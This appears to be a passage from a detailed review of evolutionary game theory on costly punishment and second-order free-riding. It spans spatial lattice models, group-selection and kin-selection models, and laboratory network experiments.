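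Adding cooperators changed the outcome at higher values of the synergy factor r. As r rose, the population went from defectors to punishers and then to mostly cooperators, with some punishers remaining. At high r, punishers did best by leaving whenever they met a defector. But punishers who always leave never punish, so they behave like second-order free-riders who move away from defectors.

The empty sites may explain part of the cooperators' success. With half the sites occupied, a player on a square lattice has two neighbours on average, so the average group has three members. If the members present share the whole pool, a player in such a group gets back more than it contributes once r exceeds 3, even if no one else contributes. Cooperators then have little need for punishers, so the result does not show that movement alone reverses the punishers' victory at r = 4.4 on a full lattice.

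### When low scorers die

Strategies can also spread through births and deaths. Mayuko Nakamaru and Yoh Iwasa compared two life histories, which differ in what a player's score affects:

- Survival-based replacement is the viability updating that Rand and colleagues used: low scorers are more likely to die, and a random neighbour's offspring fills the site.
- Under reproduction-based replacement, players die at random. Neighbours with high scores are more likely to fill the vacant site.

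Their 2005 study of punishers and plain defectors found that the replacement rule matters most in a mixed population. According to the summary in *Strict or Graduated Punishment*, punishment and cooperation could evolve in a mixed population under survival-based replacement but not under reproduction-based replacement. On a lattice, they could evolve under both. *空間構造と空白サイトを考慮した進化ゲーム* (Sekiguchi and Nakamaru, 2008), a Japanese paper on spatial games with empty sites, adds that the outcome on a full lattice depended only on the fine under the survival rule. Under the reproduction rule, it also depended on the value of a contributor's help.

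Harming a neighbour is more advantageous under the survival rule because it can open up the neighbour's site. Suppose punishing lowers the punisher's score by 1 point and the defector's by 2, and a player's chance of dying is proportional to exp(−0.1 × score), a form that Sekiguchi and Nakamaru use. Punishment then raises the defector's chance of dying by 22% and the punisher's by 11%. On a straight front, each has one neighbour of the opposing kind, so a death on either side gives the other side a one-in-four chance of taking the site. If the two were otherwise equally likely to die, the front would tend to move in the punishers' favour.

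In biology, spite is behaviour that harms both the actor and its target. Nakamaru concludes in *The coevolution of altruism and punishment* that punishment is a form of spite, and that the reward for punishing varies between models.

Under the reproduction rule, a fine directly helps other players nearby rather than the punisher who imposes it. It doesn't create a vacancy, and it doesn't directly help the punisher compete for one, because adjacent players on a square lattice have no neighbours in common and so never compete for the same vacant site. If a defector on a straight front dies, one punisher and three defectors compete to fill the gap. Two of those defectors are also on the front, where the punishers opposite them have lowered their scores with fines. This helps the punisher at the gap, who gave up none of its own score to fine them.

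This indirect help depends on punishers living close together. In a mixed population, the player who benefits from someone else's fine is no more likely than average to be a punisher.

The same example suggests why non-punishing cooperators hindered punishers on a lattice under both life histories in Nakamaru and Iwasa's 2006 study. If the two defectors beside the gap faced cooperators instead of punishers, they would keep their full scores and be more likely to fill the gap. In a mixed population, the study's punishing defectors helped contributors only under the survival rule.

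These results are compatible with the square-lattice simulations, where cooperators could slow punishers down and still lose to them. But cooperators can hinder punishers without being displaced by them, so the 2006 findings do not establish that punishers would eliminate cooperators who can survive without them.

### What empty sites change

The early lattice models filled every vacancy at once. Sekiguchi and Nakamaru allowed sites to stay empty, so players could have different numbers of neighbours. Contributors in their game give up some payoff to help each neighbour, and punishers also give up payoff to fine defectors. In the survival version, the simulation fills an empty site by copying one of the four adjacent sites, which may itself be empty.

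When the benefit of receiving help was high, empty sites let punishers win with smaller fines than they needed on a full lattice. Players inside a patch of punishers help one another and rarely die, so the patch stays full. Defectors in a patch of their own get no help, so they die more often and leave empty sites. On the full lattice, another defector would have replaced each of them immediately.

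Sekiguchi and Nakamaru illustrate this with two runs, each starting with 40% contributors, 40% defectors (both kinds combined) and 20% empty sites. Punishers won the first run, in which they started at 24% of the population and help was worth 4. Plain defectors won the second, in which punishers started at 8% and help was worth 3. The runs show the difference between full and broken patches, but not how much each change contributed, since the second had both fewer punishers and a lower benefit.

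Under the reproduction rule, empty sites made little difference when punishers faced only plain defectors. But when Sekiguchi and Nakamaru replaced some of the initial punishers with cooperators, defectors won more often at low benefits. Contributors gain little from one another when benefits are low, so they depend more on fines to reduce the defectors' chances of reproducing. Cooperators do not fine defectors, and nobody can fine an empty site that competes for the same space. The second-order free-rider problem thus returned on a lattice when punishment was most necessary.

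### Punishment that evolves by small steps

Most of these models begin with a substantial number of fully formed punishers. In *Runaway selection for cooperation and strict-and-severe punishment*, Nakamaru and Dieckmann (2011) asked whether punishment could evolve in a population that began with none. Their lattice had 30 × 30 sites, some of them empty. Help from neighbours increased a player's birth rate, while fines and the costs of helping and punishing increased its death rate. Mutation made offspring slightly different from their parents.

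Each player had a level of cooperation, a threshold below which it considered others uncooperative, and a maximum punishment. A fourth trait, strictness, determined how sharply punishment fell around the threshold. A player whose cooperation is c receives

maximum punishment × exp[−(c/threshold)^strictness].

With a strictness of 10, someone 20% below the threshold receives 90% of the maximum punishment, while someone 20% above it receives almost none. With a strictness of 1, the figures are 45% and 30%, so cooperating a little more reduces the punishment much less.

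The population started with no cooperation or punishment. Clustering allowed a little cooperation to evolve. Slight punishment then put the least cooperative players at a disadvantage, and areas with some punishment spread into areas with none. This favoured more cooperation, which favoured higher thresholds and harsher punishment. Nakamaru and Dieckmann call this feedback runaway selection. The feedback was faster when punishment was strict, and failed if strictness started at zero and evolved too slowly.

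Average cooperation stayed slightly above the average threshold, so most players escaped most of the punishment. This probably kept the cost of punishing low even as the maximum punishment rose. Second-order free-riders, who in this model punish slightly less than their neighbours, would have saved little by doing so.

Costs set the limits of the process. Nakamaru and Dieckmann made the cost of cooperating proportional to the level of cooperation raised to an exponent, and treated the cost of punishing in the same way. An exponent below one means that each further increase costs less than the last. The results fell into four cases:

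| Exponents | Result |
|---|---|
| cooperation below about 0.5 | some cooperation evolves without punishment |
| cooperation above about 1.25 | cooperation is too expensive to evolve |
| punishment above about 1.25 | punishment is too expensive to increase cooperation |
| cooperation between about 0.5 and 1.25, punishment below about 1.25 | cooperation and punishment increase together |

In a well-mixed population, cooperation and punishment never evolved together. Nakamaru and Dieckmann show mathematically that selection there acts on the severity of punishment only through its cost, and so always favours milder punishment.

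This failure depends on the replacement rule. *Strict or Graduated Punishment* also starts without cooperation or punishment, but uses survival-based replacement on a full lattice of 50 × 50 players. In games with r = 3, where each unit spent on punishment took 10 from the target, cooperation and punishment both evolved even when players met random opponents. Strict punishment produced more cooperation than graduated punishment among fixed neighbours, but graduated punishment worked better among random opponents.

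In that study, the simulation drew eight random opponents for a player, and if the player died, one of those eight filled its site, as a neighbour would. A player who had just fined an opponent could therefore take over that opponent's site, although the two would probably never meet again. This preserves the main advantage of harming others under the survival rule, even without lasting spatial structure.

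### Results that depend on the rule

The table compares the main results for punishers under different replacement rules.

| Rule | Mixed population | Fixed neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation with K = 0.5 | punishers eventually lose | punishers can displace both cooperators and defectors |
| Imitation with very weak influence of payoffs | the starting shares matter at any effective fine | a large fine removes defectors, and cooperators and punishers drift |
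| Survival-based replacement | punishment can evolve | punishers can spread, but cooperators hinder them |
| Reproduction-based replacement | punishment does not evolve | punishers can spread, but cooperators hinder them |

Under all four rules, punishers can overcome defectors when interactions are local and punishment is effective enough. In mixed populations, punishment fails under some of these rules but can succeed when replacement is based on survival.

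The finding that punishers displace cooperators who could have survived on their own has the narrowest support, because among these studies it appears only in those with fairly strong imitation. Szolnoki and Perc's punishers also won under survival-based replacement, but at r = 3.0, where cooperators would have died out even without punishers. A direct test would repeat the run at r = 4.4 under both of Nakamaru and Iwasa's life histories, with enough players to keep the punishers from dying out by chance at the start.

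## Populations split into groups linked by migration

On a lattice, punishers do best when they are separated from cooperators. In a population divided into bands or villages, everyone in a group shares the same public good, so punishers and cooperators compete directly, and cooperators never earn less than punishers. Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson argued in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (2003) that punishers can still persist, because cooperators displace them very slowly and groups with few contributors tend to lose conflicts with other groups.

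### Groups that copy and conquer one another

Shin, Vallury and colleagues (2022), in *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection*, rebuilt the model with its original parameter values. The population has 128 groups. One starts with only punishers and the rest with only defectors. Each simulated year has five steps:

1. Cooperators and punishers contribute, but each fails to do so by mistake 2% of the time.
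2. Punishers fine everyone in their group who did not contribute.
3. Each member compares payoffs with one other person, who belongs to the same group 99% of the time and to another group 1% of the time. The member adopts that person's strategy with a probability equal to the other's share of their combined payoff.
4. With a probability of 1.5%, a group comes into conflict with another, and the winner replaces the loser.
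5. Each member has a 1% chance of switching strategy at random.

"Migration" in this model means that strategies move between groups when people copy outsiders. A group's chance of winning a conflict is one half plus half the difference in the two groups' shares of contributors. If 80% contribute in one group and 20% in the other, the first wins 80% of the time. Cooperators and punishers count equally as contributors, so replacing cooperators with punishers does not change a group's chance of winning.

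Apart from mistakes, the payoffs are:

- cooperator: 1 + 0.5 × (share of contributors) − 0.2
- punisher: 1 + 0.5 × (share of contributors) − 0.2 − 0.2 × (share of defectors)
- defector: 1 + 0.5 × (share of contributors) − 0.8 × (share of punishers)

On the scale used for the square lattice, the fine β is 0.8 and the cost γ is 0.2.

Boyd and colleagues found that conflict between groups sustained cooperation only in quite small groups without punishment, but in much larger groups with it. Cooperation increased with the fine and the frequency of conflict, and decreased with the cost of punishing.

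### A disadvantage that shrinks

Subtracting the payoffs gives two differences:

- defector − cooperator = 0.2 − 0.8 × (share of punishers)
- cooperator − punisher = 0.2 × (share of defectors)

In a group without punishers, a defector earns 0.2 more than a cooperator however common defectors are, because the share of defectors does not appear in the first line. But the cooperator's lead over the punisher approaches zero as defectors disappear.

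| Share of defectors | Defector's lead over a cooperator, without punishers | Cooperator's lead over a punisher |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.002 |

Cooperators who never punish keep a small payoff lead over punishers even when there are no defectors. By mistake, 2% of intended contributions still fail, and punishing these failures lowers a punisher's payoff by about 0.004 a year.

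Under the copying rule, these leads determine how fast each strategy spreads. Without chance or random switching, defectors would grow from 1% to half of a group of cooperators in about 60 years. Cooperators would take about 3,000 years to grow from 1% to half of a group of punishers with no defectors present.

A group of contributors surrounded by groups of defectors wins all its conflicts, so the number of such groups can grow by about 1.5% a year. This is too slow to counteract the spread of defectors in a group of cooperators, where the ratio of defectors to cooperators initially grows by about 7% a year. It is faster than the spread of cooperators in a group of punishers, where the ratio of cooperators to punishers grows by only about 0.16% a year. If punishers eventually fall below a quarter of their group, defectors earn more than cooperators and start to spread. The group is then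 likely to lose its next conflict, possibly to a group that still has many punishers.

In a group of 100, the cooperators' lead of 0.004 matters less than chance, so the shares of punishers and cooperators mostly drift. Random switching threatens punishers more than this lead does, since it changes the strategy of one punisher in a hundred every year. This helps explain why Shin and colleagues found much more cooperation when they lowered the switching rate.

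On the square lattice, rare random switching between strategies instead helps punishers, because new defectors take territory only from cooperators. When punishers and cooperators share a group, the cooperators benefit from the punishers' fines, and each new defector widens the payoff gap between them. Punishers on a lattice can win because they largely avoid this direct competition with cooperators. In the group model, punishers slowly lose ground to cooperators within their groups, but survive because those groups replace others before the cooperators take over.

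### More mixing

Shin and colleagues confirmed that cooperation declines when people copy outsiders more often. Copying outsiders reduces the group differences that conflict acts on and also brings in defectors. Under the copying rule, people can imitate someone who earns less, so a punisher with a payoff of 1.3 who meets an outside defector with a payoff of 1 becomes a defector 43% of the time.

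The rules allow a rough estimate of how much mixing punishers can withstand. The estimate assumes that groups of defectors surround a group of punishers, and it leaves out cooperators, mistakes, random switching and conflict. If 1% of comparisons are with outsiders, defectors level off at about 1.5% of the group. If more than about 9% of comparisons are with outsiders, defectors arrive faster than punishers can displace them, and the group collapses. The limit would presumably be lower with cooperators present, because they do not fine anyone.

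Shin and colleagues also let people stay out of the game for a fixed income, one of the remedies proposed for well-mixed populations. In groups of 80 to 120, an income between 0.8 and 1.0 increased cooperation, but an income of 1.05 sharply reduced it. In groups of 20 to 60, no income they tried increased cooperation. They conjecture that large groups stay different from one another for longer because successful strategies spread through them more slowly, which leaves more differences for conflict between groups to act on. However, chance differences between groups are larger when groups are small.

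### Punishment that stays expensive

The punishers' disadvantage shrinks as defectors become rarer only if punishers lose payoff for each defector they punish. If they lost a fixed 0.2 a year instead, cooperators would always lead by 0.2, and the ratio of cooperators to punishers would grow by about 8% a year. Conflict would be far too slow to offset that growth. Boyd and colleagues accordingly found that fixed losses made punishment harder to sustain, as they do for pool punishers on a lattice.

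In *Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model*, Cooney (2024) studied both kinds of cost with a partial differential equation (PDE) that tracks how the make-up of groups changes. The model assumes infinitely many, very large groups, with no migration or random switching. In the main examples, contributing costs 1 and gives others a benefit of 3, but the fine is at most 0.5. Defectors therefore win in any single group, even one full of punishers, and only competition between groups can sustain contributions.

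In one version, average payoffs decide the conflicts between groups. When punishing reduced a punisher's payoff by 0.1 per defector, nearly all groups ended up consisting almost entirely of punishers, whether competition between groups was moderate or strong. When punishing reduced it by a fixed 0.1, punishers still did well under moderate competition, but groups of cooperators prevailed under strong competition.

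The payoffs suggest why. A rare defector earns 1 more than the others in a group of cooperators, but only 0.6 more in a group of punishers who pay the fixed cost. Groups of punishers therefore resist defectors better, but their members earn 1.9 each, while members of cooperators' groups earn 2. Strong competition between groups keeps defectors in check without punishment, so the cooperators' extra 0.1 decides the outcome.

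Cooney shows that if the share of contributors decides conflicts, as in the 2003 model, the cost per defector does not affect the long-run share of punishers in groups of punishers and defectors. That share depends on the fine and any fixed cost. In the simulations by Boyd and colleagues, however, a higher cost per defector reduced cooperation, probably because random switching and mixing kept supplying defectors to punish.

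Both models assume that groups with more contributors, or higher payoffs, tend to win. *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026) drops this assumption and has the groups play a social dilemma against each other, without punishment. Cooperation then survives only if the groups are arranged in space, and fails if any group can meet any other. Both models also assume that only defectors can be fined. In *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations*, Powers, Taylor and Bryson (2012) allowed defectors to punish contributors as well, and found that this could prevent cooperation across a range of group sizes and migration rates.

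### When relatives benefit from a fine

Splitting a population into groups can favour punishment even if the groups never fight. Lehmann, Rousset and colleagues (2007) analysed a population split into many groups of N individuals in *Strong Reciprocity or Strong Ferocity?*. Everyone reproduces once and dies, and a fraction m of the offspring move to other groups. The rest compete for places in the group where they were born. Helping, fining and being fined change how many offspring an individual has.

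In this model, helping neighbours never spreads by itself if it costs the helper anything. Neighbours who receive help have more offspring, but those offspring compete with the helper's own for the same places, and the two effects cancel exactly. Fining defectors, by contrast, leaves them with fewer offspring, which frees places for the offspring of everyone else in the group, many of whom may be related to the punisher.

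Relatedness, written R, measures how much more likely two members of a group are to share a trait through common descent than two individuals from different groups. It is high when groups are small and few offspring leave. Suppose first that helping and punishing are always inherited together. Rare punishers can then spread among defectors if

R × (β + 2γ + c) > c + γ,

where c is the cost of helping and the fine β and cost γ are again the most an individual can lose to each. The benefit of being helped does not appear. With 50 members per group and 10% migration, Lehmann and colleagues put relatedness at about 0.09. If helping and punishing each cost 0.01, the fine must then exceed about 0.19, or 19 times the cost of imposing it. With full mixing, R is zero and no fine is large enough.

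Lehmann and colleagues conclude that punishers spread in this case by harming those who lack their trait. Helping serves mainly as a label that shows punishers whom to spare, and another visible label would work as well. They compare this to fire ants, in which workers carrying a certain gene kill queens that lack it.

### When helping and punishing separate

The condition above leaves out the second-order free-rider, because anyone who inherits helping also inherits punishing. If offspring can inherit the two traits from different parents, some will help without punishing, and others will punish without helping. For small effects on reproduction, Lehmann and colleagues then find two conditions:

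- Helping spreads if β × (share who punish) exceeds c.
- Punishing spreads only if it costs the punisher nothing.

With a fine of 0.19 and a helping cost of 0.01, helping is worthwhile once about 5% of the population punishes. But costly punishing declines at any group size or migration rate, because its two effects on the punisher's relatives cancel out. Fines still free places for relatives, but they now also fall on relatives who punish without helping.

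The decline slows as helping becomes common, because it is proportional to the share of individuals who do not help. This is the same shrinking disadvantage as in the model by Boyd and colleagues, but without conflict between groups to offset it.

When the effects on reproduction are larger, helping and punishing can become associated even though they are inherited separately. If helping is already common enough, punishing can then spread even though it reduces the punisher's own reproduction, and more punishment favours helping. This feedback cannot start from a population of defectors, so something else has to establish helping first. Overlapping generations can do this because they prevent competition among relatives from cancelling all the benefits of help.

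The same distinction applies to culture, where a person might learn to contribute and to punish from the same teacher or from different people. If a whole group learns from one teacher, its members become more alike, which can make it easier for punishers to spread. Copying successful people, as in the 2003 model, has the opposite effect. Lehmann and colleagues calculate that, without conflict between groups, it favours punishers much less than genetic inheritance does. The success of punishers in the 2003 model therefore probably depends heavily on conflict. Cooperators are present in that model and most of the lattice models, but players copy whole strategies, so nobody combines traits from two people.

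### Group selection or kin selection

Researchers disagree about what to call the process that preserves punishers. Group selection explains a trait's spread by the success of groups in which it is common, while kin selection explains it by benefits to relatives who are likely to share it. Under Hamilton's rule, the usual summary of kin selection, a trait spreads if relatedness times the benefit exceeds the cost. *The evolution of cooperation in heterogeneous populations* (Bowles and Gintis, 2003) reported that rare punishers were very likely to spread in simulated groups. Lehmann and colleagues object that such simulations do not separate benefits to relatives from benefits to the punishers themselves, who may simply be reducing the competition around them.

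In some models, group selection and kin selection are interchangeable descriptions. Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak used group selection to describe a model in which successful groups split and replace others. In *Group selection and kin selection*, Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007) analysed the same model using kin selection and found exactly the same condition under which helping spreads. *Price's equation made clear* describes the long dispute between the two schools as largely over nothing.

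van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, disagrees. Hamilton's rule always works if the effect of one person's contribution does not depend on how many others contribute. It can fail if, for example, contributing only matters when enough others do it too. Punishment can create a dependence of this kind, since contributing in the 2003 model pays only when more than a quarter of the group punishes. van Veelen adds that people who seek out others with the same norms are alike without having inherited those norms from a common source, so "kin" may be the wrong word for them.

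The choice of name does not change what a fully specified model predicts, but it can draw attention to different assumptions. The most important assumption here is who competes with whom. The benefits of helping can cancel out when individuals compete for places within their own group, but Lehmann and colleagues show that they do not cancel out when whole groups compete across the population, as in Traulsen and Nowak's model. A model of punishment can therefore give different results for the same fine, cost and relatedness, depending on whether competition is between neighbours or between groups.

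The dispute also affects how to interpret experiments in which people pay to punish strangers they will never meet again. Boyd and colleagues offered their model to explain punishment in one-time, anonymous interactions. Lehmann and colleagues reply that punishers in such models succeed because they tend to share groups with other punishers, and that strangers in a laboratory are not grouped this way. They argue that people who punish in the laboratory are treating the experiment as a more familiar situation, and that researchers should study how participants understand the game.

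## What people do on networks

The spatial models predict that fixed neighbours help people cooperate and that effective punishment helps them further. Li, Jusup and colleagues (2018), in *Punishment diminishes the benefits of network reciprocity in social dilemma experiments*, tested both predictions with 225 students at two Chinese universities. Cooperation was much higher with fixed neighbours, but adding punishment didn't raise it further and reduced earnings.

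### Punishment on a ring

Participants played 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with two partners at a time. Their possible actions were:

- cooperate: lose 1 point and give the partner 3
- defect: gain 1 point and take 1 from the partner
- punish: lose 1 point and take 4 from the partner

In one condition, participants met new partners every round. In the other two, they kept the same two neighbours on a virtual ring throughout. Only one of the ring conditions allowed punishment. The table gives medians.

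| | New partners | Ring | Ring with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 4% | 38% | 37% |
| Defection | 96% | 62% | 52% |
| Punishment | not available | not available | 7% |
| Points per round | 0.62 | 1.52 | 0.58 |

After the first ten rounds, cooperation rose slowly on the ring without punishment and fell on the ring with it. Cooperators were also less likely to be next to one another when punishment was available. Li and colleagues suggest that people may see a fine as an attack and retaliate, even if the punisher wants to encourage cooperation.

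The ring itself probably helped cooperation because each player had so few neighbours. A player who switches from defection to cooperation loses 2 points per partner and gives each partner 4, a benefit-to-cost ratio of 2. Perc and colleagues report that many network experiments found no stable cooperation, and that later ones found it on fixed networks only when this ratio exceeded, roughly, the number of neighbours. On the ring, both were 2. When Li and colleagues gave players four neighbours, median cooperation was about 9%, with or without punishment.

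This experiment provides little evidence about second-order free-riding. In the models, punishers cooperate and punish in the same round, but participants could not do both. Cooperating and punishing also cost the same, so a player who cooperated instead of punishing saved nothing. Punishing did cost more than defecting, and participants mostly used it in place of defection.

The experiment also had no condition that combined new partners with punishment, so the results can't show whether fixed neighbours protect punishers. Li and colleagues left that condition out because earlier experiments had used a very similar setting. Each condition ran only twice, and neighbours influence one another, so the results come from few independent networks. They are evidence against the idea that punishment always strengthens cooperation on a network, but they don't show that cooperators displace punishers.

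### Networks that limit who can punish

In public goods experiments, people can contribute and punish in the same round. In *Network Architecture and Mutual Monitoring in Public Goods Experiments* (Carpenter, Kariv and Schotter, 2010), 264 students played in groups of four. All four shared the public good, but a network determined whose contributions each player could see and whom they could punish. Players received 25 tokens per round, and each token they contributed paid 0.4 to every member. Taking a token from someone cost half a token. The students played 15 rounds, keeping the same network position but changing partners each round.

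For each token contributed, a player got back the same fraction as at r = 2.0 on the square lattice, where cooperators cannot survive without punishers. Students contributed 56% of their tokens when everyone could punish everyone, and 60% in a circle where each player watched one other. They contributed less in networks where someone could not be punished. In a line where each player watched the next, no one watched the first player, who contributed only 20%.

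Second-order free-riding could explain some of the results. Each punisher took fewer tokens in the complete network, where everyone watched everyone, than in a two-way circle or a star. However, players who contributed nothing were about equally likely to be punished in all three networks (48%, 42% and 47%). Carpenter and colleagues therefore doubt that people were leaving the punishing to others. They think punishers reduced their fines because they had to guess how much the others would impose. But a person can free-ride by punishing less, as well as by not punishing at all, so the data do not clearly separate the two explanations.

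In the star, three outer players watched the same central player, and each imposed an average punishment of 0.78. In the one-way circle, each player was the only one watching their target and imposed an average of 2.67. The three outer players together thus punished slightly less than one player in the circle. They may have relied on one another to punish, but they also had a reason to be cautious, since the central player could punish them back.

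Boosey and Isaac (2016), in *Asymmetric network monitoring and punishment in public goods experiments*, tested whether people punish a target more severely when no one else can, and found no evidence that they do. Players who faced only one potential punisher contributed less than others and retaliated more often, which discouraged that punisher from imposing stronger fines. Fear of retaliation can therefore hide any effect of sole responsibility for punishing, and most of the lattice models leave out retaliation.

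In *Incomplete punishment networks in public goods games*, Leibbrandt, Ramalingam and colleagues (2014) let everyone see all contributions and varied only who could punish whom. They studied 84 groups of four students in Britain and the United States, who stayed together for 20 rounds. In each round, students could contribute up to 10 tokens and received six more to use in the punishment stage. Each contributed token again returned 0.4 to every member, and each token spent on punishment took three from its target. The table gives group averages per round.

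| Who could punish | Contributions (out of 40) | Tokens spent on punishment | Group earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | 12.5 | none | 71.5 |
| Everyone, any other member | 26.0 | 2.5 | 69.5 |
| Two separate pairs, each within the pair | 14.9 | 1.2 | 68.4 |
| The same pairs, with larger fines allowed | 16.9 | 1.7 | 67.3 |
| Three members, one another but not the fourth | 19.9 | 2.3 | 66.8 |
| The same three, with larger fines allowed | 23.7 | 1.7 | 71.3 |

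Groups of four contributed much less when members could punish only within pairs than when everyone could punish everyone else, even when the rules allowed the same maximum loss from fines. This suggests that the temptation to leave punishing to others was not the main obstacle, since a pair has no third person to leave it to. One reason pairs did worse may be that a punisher in a pair pays for the whole fine, while any increase in contributions benefits all four members. Having several potential punishers can therefore help even if some of them do little of the punishing.

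Punishment did not make groups richer, however. When everyone could punish, the extra contributions added about 8 tokens per round, but fines and the cost of imposing them took away about 10. Most of the differences in earnings between conditions were too small to be statistically reliable.

A much larger experiment found a similar pattern in groups without a network. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) recruited 7,100 people and varied 14 features of the game, including group size, from 2 to 20. In the first wave, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% but lowered a standardised measure of earnings by 11%. In a second wave, the loss was about 5% and not quite statistically significant. The effect varied widely across settings, from a 44% loss to a 43% gain. The most useful feature for predicting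 it was whether players could communicate, which has no equivalent in the lattice models.

The cost and size of fines also matter. *Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks* (Bond, 2019) analysed laboratory games as networks of people who had played together. Cooperative behaviour spread further and lasted longer when punishment was cheap and strong. But *If Cooperation Is Likely Punish Mildly* (Jiang, Perc and Szolnoki, 2013) found that severe fines were not necessarily better than mild ones with the same cost to the punisher. Its experiments used the snowdrift game, a milder dilemma than the prisoner's dilemma, and severe fines had clear benefits only when cooperation was very unlikely without punishment. Similarly, in the lattice maps, punishers need larger fines when contributions bring a lower return.

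### Do people copy better-paid neighbours?

In most of the lattice models, strategies spread because players copy neighbours who earn more. Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, tested whether people do this, using 400 students in groups of 16. Each group played a prisoner's dilemma for 25 rounds on a 4 × 4 lattice with wrapped edges. Two cooperators earned €0.30 each and two defectors €0.10 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned €0.40 and the cooperator earned nothing. Players in fifteen groups kept the same neighbours throughout, while those in the other ten changed positions every round.

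At the start, 62% of decisions matched the rule of copying the most successful neighbour, or keeping one's own strategy if it had done best. This overstates how much people imitated, because with only two options a random choice matches the rule half the time. If the 38% of decisions that broke the rule were random, another 38% probably matched it by luck, leaving 24% as real imitation. The share that broke the rule fell by about 4% per round, to roughly 15% by the last round.

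People were more likely to switch to a neighbour's strategy when that neighbour earned more, as the models assume. They did not always copy a better-paid neighbour, but payoffs influenced them enough that Traulsen and colleagues warn against relying on results for weak selection. Wang and colleagues' formulas assume weak selection, which is a reason to be cautious about them.

Random switching is a more serious problem for the spatial mechanism. Cooperators whose four neighbours had all cooperated still switched 28% of the time, and defectors whose four neighbours had all defected switched 25% of the time. On the square lattice, mutation rates of about 1% were enough for defectors to take over. The comparison is rough because some people may have switched deliberately. For example, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators might defect to exploit them. Switching this often breaks up patches,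 whatever the reason. Traulsen and colleagues found no stable clusters of cooperators and no significant difference in cooperation between fixed and changing neighbours.

Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, likewise found that people changed strategy in the same way whether or not their neighbours stayed the same. This behaviour did not match the usual models in which a lattice promotes cooperation.

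In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) compared two versions of a 50-round game on 4 × 4 lattices to isolate the effect of seeing others' earnings. Of the 144 participants, 80 could see their neighbours' earnings, while 64 could see only their neighbours' actions. Cooperation fell from about 50% to 30% in both versions, but participants who could see earnings responded more strongly when a neighbour earned much more than they did. Grujić and Lenaerts consider this evidence of imitation, although they note that it could also be an emotional reaction to inequality.

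The experiment's payoffs met the condition for cooperation on fixed networks, since the ratio of benefit to cost (five) exceeded each player's number of neighbours (four). The researchers had expected 45% to 60% cooperation but observed only 30% to 40%, and defectors earned more than cooperators. Meeting the condition therefore does not guarantee that a network will protect cooperators.

These imitation experiments offer some evidence that people copy successful neighbours' decisions to cooperate or defect. They did not include punishment, so they don't show whether people also copy a habit of punishing. To do so, people would have to notice the habit and compare its payoff with that of cooperating without punishing, and in the lattice models the two payoffs can differ very little.

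### Who punishes, and whom

Second-order free-riders are common among real people. *Cooperation and Punishment* classified 628 people by how they responded to others' contributions and whom they chose to punish. About 35% of conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do, did not punish, while 32% of free-riders punished people who contributed little. The free-riders who punished resemble the models' punishing defectors, who survive on the square lattice only under narrow conditions. In most people, though, cooperation and punishment went together as expected.

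Such figures measure what people do in a short experiment, not which behaviour would spread. Cooperators who do not punish could make up a large share of a population whether punishers are slowly displacing them or being displaced by them.

Antisocial punishment varies more between places. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same public goods game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Each member had 20 tokens per round, each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every member, and each token spent on punishment took three from its target. Students in Boston rarely punished people who contributed as much as they did or more, but students in some other cities punished such contributors as severely as free-riders.

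Average contributions in the game with punishment ranged from 29% to 90% across the cities, compared with about 25% to 58% without it. Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions, and free-riders there responded less to fines. Revenge seems to be one cause of antisocial punishment, because people fined in one round tended to punish contributors more in the next. It was also more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law.

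Herrmann and colleagues define antisocial punishment more broadly than the lattice models do, since the punisher may also be a contributor. For example, their definition covers someone who contributes 15 tokens and fines another person who also contributes 15.

Bruhin, Janizzi and Thöni (2019) reanalysed the data and found two types of punisher. About 65% punished only free-riders, while 35% also punished people who contributed at least as much as they did. They found no type that punished only contributors, as the antisocial punishers do in Szolnoki and Perc's model. Real antisocial punishers may be closer to defectors who fine everyone, which the model leaves out, though many real ones contribute something themselves.

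### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments shows whether separation protects punishers from cooperators, partly because the networks are too small. On a 4 × 4 lattice with the groups of the spatial public goods game, each player would share a group with 10 of the other 15. A strip of defectors has to be three players wide to stop cooperators on one side from benefiting from punishers on the other, and on this lattice that would leave a single row for everyone else. *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation* (Gallotti and Grujić, 2019) uses data from a larger network, a lattice of 169 students, but they played a prisoner's dilemma without the option to punish. *Statistical Modeling of Networked Evolutionary Public Goods Games* (2025) describes newer experiments, but their games had only six players and seven rounds.

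Time is an even greater limit on experiments with people. In the lattice run at r = 4.4, punishers took between 1,000 and 2,000 iterations to eliminate the cooperators. Li and colleagues took about an hour to run 50 rounds, so 2,000 would take about 40 hours. Alsobay and colleagues' sample, by contrast, was large enough to fill an 84 × 84 lattice.

People can also decide each round whether to contribute and whom to punish. A player who fines a defector once and then stops is a punisher in one round and a cooperator in the next. An experiment could let strategies spread as they do in the models by asking participants to keep one strategy for several rounds, showing them their neighbours' strategies and total earnings, and then letting them switch. Participants would have to choose separately whether to contribute and whether to punish, with an added cost for punishing. The experiment would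 also need to test fixed and changing neighbours, each with and without punishment.

The share of cooperation alone would not identify the mechanism. Researchers would need to measure:

- **Separation:** whether punishers and cooperators become neighbours less often than chance would predict, with defectors between them. Li and colleagues measured how often cooperators were next to one another, but not this.
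- **Performance against defectors:** whether punishers earn more than cooperators relative to the defectors beside them, and lose less ground.
- **The path of replacement:** whether positions pass from cooperators to defectors and then to punishers. If cooperators mostly became punishers directly, persuasion or fear of fines would be a better explanation than indirect territorial competition.
- **Random switching:** how often people change strategy without a better-paid neighbour to copy, since frequent switching could prevent patches from lasting.

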